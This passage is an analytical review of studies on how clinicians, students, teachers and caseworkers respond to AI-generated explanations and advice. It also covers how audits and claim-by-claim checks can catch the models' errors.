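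All four kinds of advice cost laypeople about 1.6 to 1.7 points when the AI was wrong for every point they gained when it was right. (The losses are larger because people who are right 70% of the time have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.) The text changed how strongly people followed the AI, but it did not help them choose when to follow it. Whether such an explanation is worth having then depends on how good the AI is. On these figures, the text beats the plain prediction if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time:

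4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.58,

where 4.8 is the extra gain from the text when the AI is right, 6.5 is the extra loss when it is wrong, and p is the AI's accuracy. The classifier was right 83% of the time, so the text came out ahead. The estimate assumes that people would trust a worse system just as much, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

One of the preprint's examples is much like the hypothetical mole on the forearm. The classifier had called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified this by writing that one half did not match the other. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V seldom made up features outright and more often cited a criterion that the mole met only partly or unclearly. A layperson has no way of knowing how much asymmetry is normal.

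Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople still gained about 9 to 12 points more from GPT-4V's text than from poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs. When the AI was wrong, the text weakened the link between laypeople's confidence and their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how a doctor could then have to both diagnose a patient and talk them out of an answer they already believe.

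Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V a photograph and a separate classifier's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the prediction. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached it, and the prompt did not let GPT-4V disagree. Its explanations are post-hoc rationales for another model's answer, so they could be faithful to the classifier's process only by chance. A model that explains its own answer might at least hedge when it is unsure. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made the tone more confident.

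### Physicians and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no information about the patients, and typed up to three diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a common rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases.

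Clinicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the plain prediction and by 17.7 points with GPT-4V's text. On average, they performed best without any explanation, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the effect of adding the text runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the text may have made no difference or even helped slightly.

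Wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues infer that the physicians relied on their own expertise, which Columbia DBMI calls a firewall. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. On average, about 38 physicians saw each kind of explanation, and each of them saw two or three wrong predictions. Together they would have had about 11 correct answers on those cases without the advice.

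Accuracy scores also don't capture every case in which physicians followed bad advice. Suppose a physician looks at a photograph of lymphoma and writes "psoriasis", then changes this to "eczema" because the AI suggested it. Both diagnoses are wrong, so the score does not change. To find out whether physicians resisted the AI's bad advice, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnoses, as Spitzer and colleagues did.

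The physicians were also slow to adopt correct advice. If wrong advice changed nothing, the average gain of 21.5 points implies a gain of about 27 points in the cases where the AI was right. The physicians would then have put the correct diagnosis first in only about four in ten of those cases, although it was on the screen. Many listed it second or third. When all three diagnoses are counted, their accuracy rose by 43.5 points, from 16.1%. Physicians this reluctant to change their first choice will look resilient to wrong advice whatever explanation they see.

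The 320 medical students did the same task, so they are a fairer comparison than the laypeople. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on images the AI also got right. After statistical adjustment, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential, and participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than the others.

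This measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a roughly 70% to 80% chance of missing all two or three of the images the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. For a layperson who ignored the AI, the chance would be only about 9%, because the two-way choice was much easier. The better diagnosticians among the physicians and students would look more independent even if the AI influenced everybody equally. The same flaw weakens the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%), because the definition itself makes less accurate people more likely to be counted as deferential.

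The one apparent benefit of the written explanations for physicians was better confidence calibration. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with GPT-4V's text and 0.08 without AI. Unlike the other explanations, the text did not weaken this link when the AI was wrong. If the finding holds up, it matters in practice, because doctors who know when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient. But correlation measures only part of calibration. It would be just as high if every physician were 40 points too confident, as long as the more confident ones were right more often. The text also raised average confidence by 3.5 points.

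### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In half of the conditions, participants answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the other half, they saw the advice together with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered after the advice disappeared from the screen.

The share of deferential participants was higher when the advice came first. The average increase among laypeople was 8.4 percentage points. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, with GPT-4V's text. Columbia DBMI's statement that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer is based on these figures. In the preprint, however, the increase was not statistically significant in either group once the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. The figures also rely on the same questionable measure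 of deference.

The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The groups differed by 0.5 points among laypeople and 2.0 among physicians, both well within what chance could produce. The comparison is not quite even, because those who answered first could still see the advice when they made their final decision, whereas the others had to remember it.

Early advice may also help. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial with simulated patients in which Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015) gave general practitioners a list of possible diagnoses. The list improved their accuracy if they received it before forming a first idea, but hardly helped afterwards. People who have not yet made up their minds are easier to influence, whether the advice is right or wrong. The anchoring effect that Xu and colleagues describe is plausible, but their data do not establish it.

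### Why the two experiments differ

Compared with plain advice, written reasoning seemed to help the radiologists and, if anything, to hinder the primary care physicians. The plausible range was a gain of 0.3 to 14.2 points for the radiologists, and a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4 for the physicians. The results may not conflict, since a small benefit of one to four points is compatible with both.

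If the difference is real, it is most likely because the two teams changed different things. When Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, its answers also changed and became slightly better. Xu and colleagues kept the AI's predictions the same and varied only what accompanied them, so their study is a cleaner test of explanations. Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment is closer to the choice a hospital faces when it sets up a model, since the hospital gets the better answers along with the reasoning. But the result doesn't show that doctors need to read the reasoning, because a hospital could have the model reason first and show only the diagnosis.

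The explanations were also produced differently. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning while working towards its own answer, so an odd step might have warned the reader of a mistake. GPT-4V was given a finished verdict to explain, so its explanation could not reveal a mistake in this way. However, the radiologists did not catch more errors with the chain-of-thought than with the standard output, so this difference does not seem to explain the differing results.

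The readers' knowledge may matter more. A radiologist can look at a scan and check most of what GPT-4 wrote about it. The primary care physicians recognised one in nine skin conditions from photographs, so they were not experts at that task, although both accounts of the study treat them as experts. They may have known enough to distrust the bullet points without being able to confirm them. The radiologists also had a short history of each patient, while the physicians had only the photograph, unlike in a normal consultation.

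The laypeople and physicians also did different tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. The laypeople chose between two answers and were right 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could noticeably lower their accuracy. The physicians had hundreds of possible answers and were usually wrong even without advice, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Training probably does protect people from wrong advice to some extent, as the difference between physicians and students suggests, but the size of that protection can't be determined from these tasks.

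### When clinicians ignore good advice

In both experiments, explanations may have mattered more for accepting right advice than for rejecting wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) measured both in a study where 125 people from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Fifty of the readers were radiologists, and the rest were other physicians or trainees, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). They read every scan three times in separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial.

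Readers lost more accuracy by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice, partly because the AI gave right advice more often. If an AI is right on 40 scans and wrong on 10, rejecting a tenth of the right advice causes four mistakes, while accepting three-tenths of the wrong advice causes three. The balance would shift if the AI were less accurate, or if the researchers counted harm to patients instead of wrong answers, since a missed haemorrhage can kill and a false alarm usually leads only to a second look.

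With annotations, readers ignored correct advice less often and performed better, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). That figure includes the effect of the prediction itself, so it overstates what the annotations added. Readers were also 1.8 seconds faster per scan with annotations than without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

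Other clinicians also neglect good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals judged knee scans, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and other material before seeing the AI's opinion. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 points on average. Ignoring it was a more common and more damaging mistake than trusting it too much. The primary care physicians who left a correct diagnosis in second or third place fit this pattern.

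Explanations can help specialists working in their own field, but not all of them benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* measured accuracy as the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly. The 76 dermatologists in the study averaged 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Results also vary between studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, counts 53 studies in which explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty were a prominent feature, and reports both positive and negative effects.

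The annotations on the brain scans made a diagnosis easier to check than most written explanations do. They showed the radiologist where to look again, and the radiologist could often see whether there was blood. By contrast, confirming that a mole is asymmetric does not settle whether it is a melanoma.

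## How are explanations checked in education and in other decisions about people?

A radiologist can check much of what a model writes about a scan, but students usually read an explanation because they don't know the subject yet. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. The student will probably believe it, since it sounds sensible. A teacher would spot the mistake, but only if they read the message. Teachers can read explanations before students do, or check a sample afterwards, when some students may already have learned the mistake.

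### Explanations given to learners

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested what happens when nobody checks. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. One group of 37 received no explanations, another received correct AI-generated ones, and the third received plausible but misleading ones, which often started from accurate premises. Solan (2026), in the news report *Study*, gives these results:

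| Explanations | Correct answers (%) | Mean confidence (three-point scale) | Wrong answers that matched the misleading text's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.42 | 25 |
| Correct | 23 | 1.90 | 30 |
| Misleading | 9 | 1.92 | 70 |

Misleading explanations cut students' accuracy by more than half, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Both kinds raised confidence by about the same amount. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but students given misleading ones were about equally confident either way.

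In the misleading group, about 64% of all answers were the wrong option that the text promoted (70% of the 91% that were wrong). Without explanations, about 20% were. Correct explanations had surprisingly little effect, since students who can't tell good explanations from bad ones should follow both about equally. Perhaps the misleading texts argued for one option while the correct ones left students to draw the conclusion. If so, the trial exaggerates the imbalance between harm and benefit. The questions were also very hard for this group, since guessing among five options would give 20%.

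Learners can miss most of a chatbot's errors even when they have better sources to check. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study by Li and colleagues, who programmed a statistics chatbot to make factual errors. The 177 learners had an online textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting problems, but they reported only about 15% of the errors, close to the share of hallucinations that junior clinicians caught in GPT-4o's output. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for the others. The study's abstract, *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025), describes the setting as quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain some of that gap.

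Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for beginners. Training may not help enough. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* reports that Waldock and colleagues found medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after training.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues report a more reassuring result in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025). They gave 252 learners twelve maths problems with feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or with no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than learners who had no feedback. Those given wrong feedback also took longer and felt more confused, and the researchers suggest they noticed the errors and thought harder. But the abstract reports no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the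 time. That group's experience is closer to using a real chatbot, because people soon learn to distrust one that is always wrong.

Teachers can't rely on students' complaints to find the errors that matter most. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams and found some errors that students would notice, such as marking €0.30 wrong when the expected answer was 30 cents. It also found convincing but wrong explanations of statistical concepts, which students would probably miss.

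A tutor can check every AI message before a pupil sees it, at least in a small trial. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, describes maths tutoring for 165 pupils in five UK schools. Seventeen tutors reviewed 3,617 messages from LearnLM, a model that Google adapted for teaching, and sent 74.4% of them unedited. They most often edited messages to change the pace of the conversation (44.3% of edits), because pupils lost patience with repeated questions.

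The tutors found five factual errors, equivalent to 0.1% of all messages, when they went back over the messages they had edited or rewritten. This count leaves out any error they had originally approved. After a supervised LearnLM session, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The difference could be due to chance. No pupils used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show what the checking contributed.

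Experts can also check a sample of explanations afterwards. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), two experts rated a model's explanations of hints for logic problems on a four-point scale. They gave averages of 3.90 for consistency and 3.09 for clarity, but only 2.24 for justification, which a student would need to understand why a step is right. A language model that applied the same criteria was more lenient on justification, so a school that left the checking to a model could overrate the explanations.

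Teachers have to check whether an explanation leaves the student something to work out, as well as whether it is true, because even an accurate explanation may teach little if it does the student's thinking. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised maths with GPT-4. Students with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than those who practised with a textbook and notes. A version that gave hints avoided this harm but brought no gain.

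Supervision might change what students gain from AI. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast Teng and colleagues' trial with a study of 372 senior medical students who used AI under experienced clinicians for a year. Students who used AI more reported better AI literacy later, which was associated with better critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and the study provides little evidence about written explanations because their tools read images or drew on patient records.

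### Feedback and grades with reasons

A teacher who reviews feedback on a student's work usually knows the subject and has the student's answer, so they can check the feedback properly. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 feedback drafts that GPT-4 and later DeepSeek-V3 had written for 117 teachers. The teachers still sent 77.8% of the drafts unedited, and 57 teachers never edited any.

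The teachers who never edited a draft may not have been careless, because many of them probably saw just a handful. The average teacher reviewed 11.5 drafts, and a few reviewed far more. The teachers had also marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model wrote anything. The feedback therefore justified a judgement the teacher had already made, and the study cannot show whether a model's reasons would change a teacher's mark.

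When teachers did edit, they mostly shortened the text, from an average of 48 words to 41. Among distinct messages, they edited 28% of those with a fuller explanation and 16% of those with little more than what was right or wrong. Some edits were corrections. In one, the teacher replaced congratulations to a student with a comment that the answer was generic and incomplete. Nobody counted the errors in the drafts that teachers left unedited, so the share of errors they caught is unknown.

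*AI Knows Best?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether reasons sway an educator. Tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring responses, either with one of several kinds of AI advice or with none. When the AI's label was wrong and came without reasons, tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the others 75.5%, though some of them would have been wrong without the label too. Adding written reasons made people follow wrong advice more often, whereas highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. With written reasons, the tutors were no longer significantly better than the others at resisting wrong advice.

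A model can also give good reasons for a mark that a human marker would not give. *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025) compared a model's scores for student answers with human scores. In one dataset, 96% of the model's explanations fitted the marking criteria when the two scores matched, and 42% did when they differed. Annotators preferred the model's score in 24% of the disagreements. The human marker may have made a mistake in some of these cases, and in others a convincing explanation may have led annotators to prefer a worse score. The figures don't show how often each happened.

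There is little evidence on how teachers check AI grading, although schools already use it. In the classrooms covered by *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), AI graded a median of 92.2% of students' submitted work. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) surveyed 13 of the 19 teachers in a pilot, and none had made major changes to the AI's marking criteria. Neither these figures nor Borchers and colleagues' data show how long teachers spend checking a grade and the reasons given for it, or how often those reasons lead them to change the grade.

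### Teaching and examination material

Teachers have more time to check material that they prepare in advance, and one mistake in it can affect a whole class. Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, tested GPT-4o on a demanding kind of material, the stations of a clinical exam. Medical students perform a clinical task at each station, and an examiner marks them using a grid. Seven physicians trained as examiners assessed five stations from GPT-4o and five from a teacher without knowing which were which. A station counted as ready to use if at least four of them judged it good enough for students.

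All five of the teacher's stations passed, but only one of GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's clinical scenarios were mostly realistic. The main weakness was its marking grids, which sometimes didn't match the learning objectives or the case. A faulty grid is worse than a clumsy scenario because students can lose marks for doing the right thing. One station included a generated chest X-ray with an extra rib and no sign of the pneumonia it was supposed to show.

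GPT-4o's stations took a median of 24 minutes to produce, including proofreading, compared with 54 minutes for the teacher's. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but GPT-4o was faster in all five pairs, and this test cannot give a lower p-value with only five pairs. The larger problem is that the 24 minutes did not include the major revision that four of the stations needed. The researchers also spent 24 hours developing the prompt. At 29 minutes saved per station, it would take about 50 stations to recover that time.

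This small pilot used a model from August 2024, and the same teacher developed the prompt and wrote the competing stations. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, recommend measuring whether such tools reduce teachers' work or leave them with more editing.

### Caseworkers who advise on food benefits

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment with professionals outside medicine and teaching. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with a rationale from GPT-4o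 or GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were wrong.

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, and even suggestions that were only 53% to 73% accurate raised it by 8. The table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion. Its last column gives the accuracy a chatbot would need before its suggestions did more good than harm:

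loss from a wrong suggestion / (gain from a right one + loss from a wrong one).

| Questions | Correct without suggestion (%) | With right suggestion (%) | With wrong suggestion (%) | Chatbot accuracy needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0 | 85.4 | 29.7 | 81 |
| Medium (11) | 53.9 | 79.1 | 22.2 | 56 |
| Hard (20) | 22.4 | 67.7 | 13.2 | 17 |
| All (35) | 38.0 | 72.9 | 18.5 | 36 |

On hard questions, even an inaccurate chatbot would help, because caseworkers had few correct answers to lose. On easy ones, it would have to be right about 81% of the time to help. A chatbot built for these caseworkers scored 76% to 82% on the questions in the experiment, though it may do better on easy ones. The 81% threshold is also probably too high, because Gosciak and colleagues sorted the questions by how well the group without suggestions did, which makes the loss on easy questions look larger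 than it is.

The caseworkers could hardly tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed a similar share of suggestions whatever its quality. They also ignored many correct suggestions. When every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. The median time per question was about the same with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds), so caseworkers did not add time to check the suggestions.

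The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other outside tools, so they weren't supposed to look up the rules. Every suggestion came with a rationale, so the experiment also can't show whether caseworkers would have done better or worse with the answer alone.

### Experiments that varied the reasons

Two other experiments did vary the reasons, but neither tested professionals doing their own work. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Participants answered 72.5% correctly when the AI's prediction came with a language model's explanation, and 48.5% with the prediction alone. With explanations, they accepted more of the correct predictions (89.2% against 62.5%) and answered more questions correctly when the prediction was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). These rates imply that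 the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so participants with explanations outperformed it.

This is a clearer benefit than any in the medical experiments with written reasons. Much of the difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to test an argument about it. A lawyer checking a model's legal advice may first have to find and read the relevant cases.

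Hiring decisions depend more on outside information. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 online participants acted as hiring managers and received advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro with varying amounts of reasoning. In one phase, they had relevant information about the candidates that the model lacked. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust in the advice but made them use their own knowledge less. Laziness does not explain this well, because they had made an initial decision before seeing the advice. A real manager who has interviewed a candidate could also give too little weight to what they learned.

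Most studies of professionals who do this work have not measured whether explanations improve their decisions. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), expert mortgage underwriters preferred the explanations of a specially trained model to those of a model without that training, but this doesn't show that they would approve better loans. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, lists comparing predictions with and without a rationale as an experiment still to be done.

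### How soon does anyone learn of an error?

In medicine, a biopsy can show within days that a diagnosis was wrong. Lawyers may find out about some errors just as quickly and more publicly, because judges and opposing lawyers can look up the cases cited in a court filing. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes US courts penalising lawyers over material fabricated by AI. In early cases, the lawyers often said they had not known that AI could invent information, but professional guidance has since weakened that defence. Errors are harder to catch when the cited case is real but doesn't support the argument, and an opposing lawyer may never see a private letter of advice.

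Feedback on benefits decisions is slower and often missing. In California, the county's notice is often the only visible justification for a decision on food benefits, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). An applicant can contest the decision, but *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) found that vague reasons left rejected applicants unable to fix what was wrong. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment may get even less feedback, because if they wrongly tell a client not to apply, the client has no decision to contest.

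Employers can see how the people they hired perform, but they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

In teaching, how quickly errors are noticed depends on the task. Eedi's platform repeated the original question right after each tutoring session, so a tutor could see within minutes whether the pupil had corrected the mistake. A misunderstood concept may not show until an exam months later. A wrong grade may be noticed only if the student complains, which students have little reason to do when the grade is too high.

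## How should the professional's check be organised?

If an error may take months to surface, or may never surface, an organisation has to look for it. Experts can audit a sample of the model's answers before it goes into use, and somebody can keep sampling afterwards. A professional can also review each explanation before acting on it.

Only a review before the answer is used can protect the patient being treated. The doctor may also know something missing from the record, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. But a single doctor sees too few answers to notice that the model keeps misreading the same abbreviation.

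An audit puts hundreds of answers side by side, which makes such patterns visible. It also leaves time for experiments that a busy clinic has no time for, such as swapping an image or planting a hint to learn what the model responds to. Its weakness is rare errors. If an error affects a share p of all answers, the probability that a random sample of n answers contains no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

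If an error occurs in one answer per thousand, a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no instance of it, and a sample of 1,469 still has a 23% chance. An audit before deployment also can't show how clinicians will react to the advice.

Monitoring helps with both problems, because cases accumulate and clinicians are using the answers in real care. It can also catch changes, such as a model update or a gradual decline in how often staff check the answers. But it finds an error only after the error has reached someone.

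### An audit of 1,469 answers in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that other organisations could copy. It covered 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinicians could click a button in the patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o. They did so in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample from the consultations that used the tool's most detailed type of query, keeping each age group in proportion, and ended up with 1,469 cases.

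The clinics' operator, Penda Health, recruited 30 Kenyan doctors to review the answers. The doctors attended a half-day workshop and then scored 30 cases that four physicians from the research team had already scored. To continue, their scores had to stay close to the team's, and all 30 doctors met this requirement. They judged the answers mainly against Kenyan guidelines, in batches of 30, with a limit on the number of batches to prevent fatigue. For a random tenth of the cases, a second doctor scored the answers without seeing the first doctor's scores.

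The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 answers (3.4%) and potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), including 37 that they considered a major concern. Some hallucinations were simple misreadings. For example, GPT-4o took a clinician's abbreviation "FGC", short for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. In other cases the model applied sound knowledge without accounting for local conditions. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is at about 1,800 metres, where the air contains less oxygen.

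A check for fabricated statements (hallucinations) alone would have missed at least 65 of the 115 harmful answers, because only 50 answers contained any. The reviewers also judged all but 14 of the 1,469 answers to be wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, including at least 101 of the harmful ones. The most common problems were a drug that did not suit the case (54 answers) and failure to mention a serious diagnosis (37).

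Clinicians followed 67 of the harmful recommendations (58%) at least in part, though follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. Agweyu and colleagues contrast this with the 22% of helpful recommendations that clinicians followed. The contrast may exaggerate how readily clinicians follow bad advice. Most of the major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a mistaken treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. In such cases, a clinician who changed nothing would appear to have followed the model, whereas following helpful advice meant making a change.

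In the audit, a single reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, which may reflect a strict reviewer more than dangerous answers. Double-scoring a random tenth of the cases does little to settle this, because those 147 or so cases would contain only about four major concerns. This weakness in the design would be easy to fix. An organisation that copies the audit should send every flagged answer, and a sample of the unflagged ones, to a second reviewer.

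The Kenyan clinics began using the tool in February 2024, but the operator didn't advertise for reviewers until January 2025. A hospital could do this review earlier by running the model on past cases and hiding its answers from clinicians, but it wouldn't learn which advice they follow. One audit isn't enough. Agweyu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, like that for new drugs, because companies often update their models.

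### How doctors check single answers

Between audits, the check depends on what each doctor does with each answer. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Fifteen used AI daily or several times a week, and 12 had noticed hallucinations, such as invented references.

Twelve trainees said they compared the model's answers with guidelines or standard reference works. Nine relied on their own medical knowledge to filter out mistakes, six looked at the sources the model cited, and six questioned the model further. Four discarded an answer if they could not resolve a contradiction.

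Comparing the model's output with a guideline is the best of these habits, because it brings in evidence that the model did not write. Doctors can rely on their own knowledge only if they already know enough about the case. One trainee said that to notice an error "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". But 14 of the 17 trainees used the model for ideas, often for diagnoses they had not considered, and these are likely to be the ones they know least about. Questioning the model produces more text from the same source, and some trainees had found that its replies acknowledged mistakes only when they contradicted it.

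Nine trainees at least made their own assessment before using the model to confirm it, though the evidence favouring that order is weak. Nine also described a false sense of security, for instance when the model agreed with them. Working alone may make relying on the model more tempting. One trainee remarked that a hospital doctor can call a senior colleague, while a doctor in general practice is more inclined to ask the AI.

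Doctors may check less carefully on a busy afternoon than they say they do in interviews. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, also based on interviews, reports similar habits among US and Dutch physicians, including rereading and relying on gut feeling. One Dutch doctor described accepting an answer because it "looks right", which tests only whether the answer is plausible.

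### One recommendation, claim by claim

A more systematic check divides the explanation into separate claims. In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor on Monday because urinating hurts. On Wednesday the laboratory result arrives, and a model recommends five days of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Its explanation contains four claims: she has painful urination, the bacteria in her urine are sensitive to nitrofurantoin, she is allergic to penicillin, and the national guideline lists nitrofurantoin as a first choice for bladder infections.

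The doctor can check this in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims that could each be true or false independently, and add any assumption that the conclusion needs.
2. Link each claim to the part of the record, the image or the published source that could confirm it.
3. Open that source and judge whether it says so.
4. Judge whether the conclusion follows for this patient.

| Claim | Where the doctor looks | What the doctor finds |
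|---|---|---|
| Urination is painful | Monday's notes | True |
| The bacteria are sensitive to nitrofurantoin | Laboratory report | True |
| She is allergic to penicillin | Allergy list | True |
| The guideline lists nitrofurantoin as a first choice | The guideline | True for infections confined to the bladder |
| Her infection is confined to the bladder (assumed, not stated) | The whole record | Doubtful: on Wednesday a nurse noted a fever and pain in her right side |

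Fever and pain in the side suggest that the infection has reached a kidney. Nitrofurantoin collects in the urine but does not reach an effective level in kidney tissue, so she needs a different drug. The model's recommendation is wrong even though all four of its claims are true and all of its sources exist.

Medical rules have exceptions, so one more fact can overturn a conclusion without making any of the claims that supported it false, which cannot happen in a mathematical proof. The doctor therefore has to read the parts of the record that the explanation did not use.

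A model can also cite genuine guidance that doesn't apply to the patient. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes an answer that cited US guidance to justify a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The guidance excludes patients whose LDL cholesterol is above 190 mg/dL, and this patient's was 195. A doctor who only confirmed that the guidance existed, or that it recommended statins, would have missed this. The report adds that the statin might still be appropriate, so the doctor should reject the reason without necessarily rejecting the treatment.

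### Does checking save any work?

By the end of the four steps, the doctor has read the laboratory report, the allergy list, the guideline and the record. Choosing an antibiotic without the model would take no more reading than this, so the model saves almost no work if the doctor fully checks this recommendation.

A common argument is that checking a proposal is often easier than producing one, and an example from the Kenyan audit supports this. A clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, and GPT-4o flagged that her blood count showed anaemia with unusually small red cells. Noticing the anaemia was the hard part; once it was flagged, the clinician could confirm it from the blood count, and added it to the notes.

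Each argument is right about a different kind of claim. A doctor can confirm that a patient has anaemia from a single line in a laboratory report, but has to search the whole record to confirm that it contains no reason to avoid nitrofurantoin. Checking therefore takes longer when a suggestion depends on something being absent than when it depends on something being present. Treatment recommendations usually depend on both.

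The few measurements of time are for documents, which are simpler to check than decisions. In *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*, reviewing and signing an AI-generated draft took a median of 2 minutes, compared with 17 minutes to write one by hand. All the drafts were about one patient, and the times don't show how carefully anyone read the drafts.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's history of heart failure. They took an average of 9.45 minutes with a summary that listed its source notes and 10.30 minutes with the record alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who relied more on the summary finished sooner (a correlation of −0.62 between use and time). When given the summary,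 the physicians answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, so much of any time saved probably came from not opening the record. Their accuracy was not measurably worse, which suggests that trusting these summaries was reasonable, but a test with eight physicians would be unlikely to detect a rare, serious error.

Better links can make the second step easier. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) built a display in which clicking any sentence of a summary opens the original note at the matching sentence. In trials with invented patients, 46 clinicians rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average. The researchers did not measure whether the clinicians worked faster or caught more errors.

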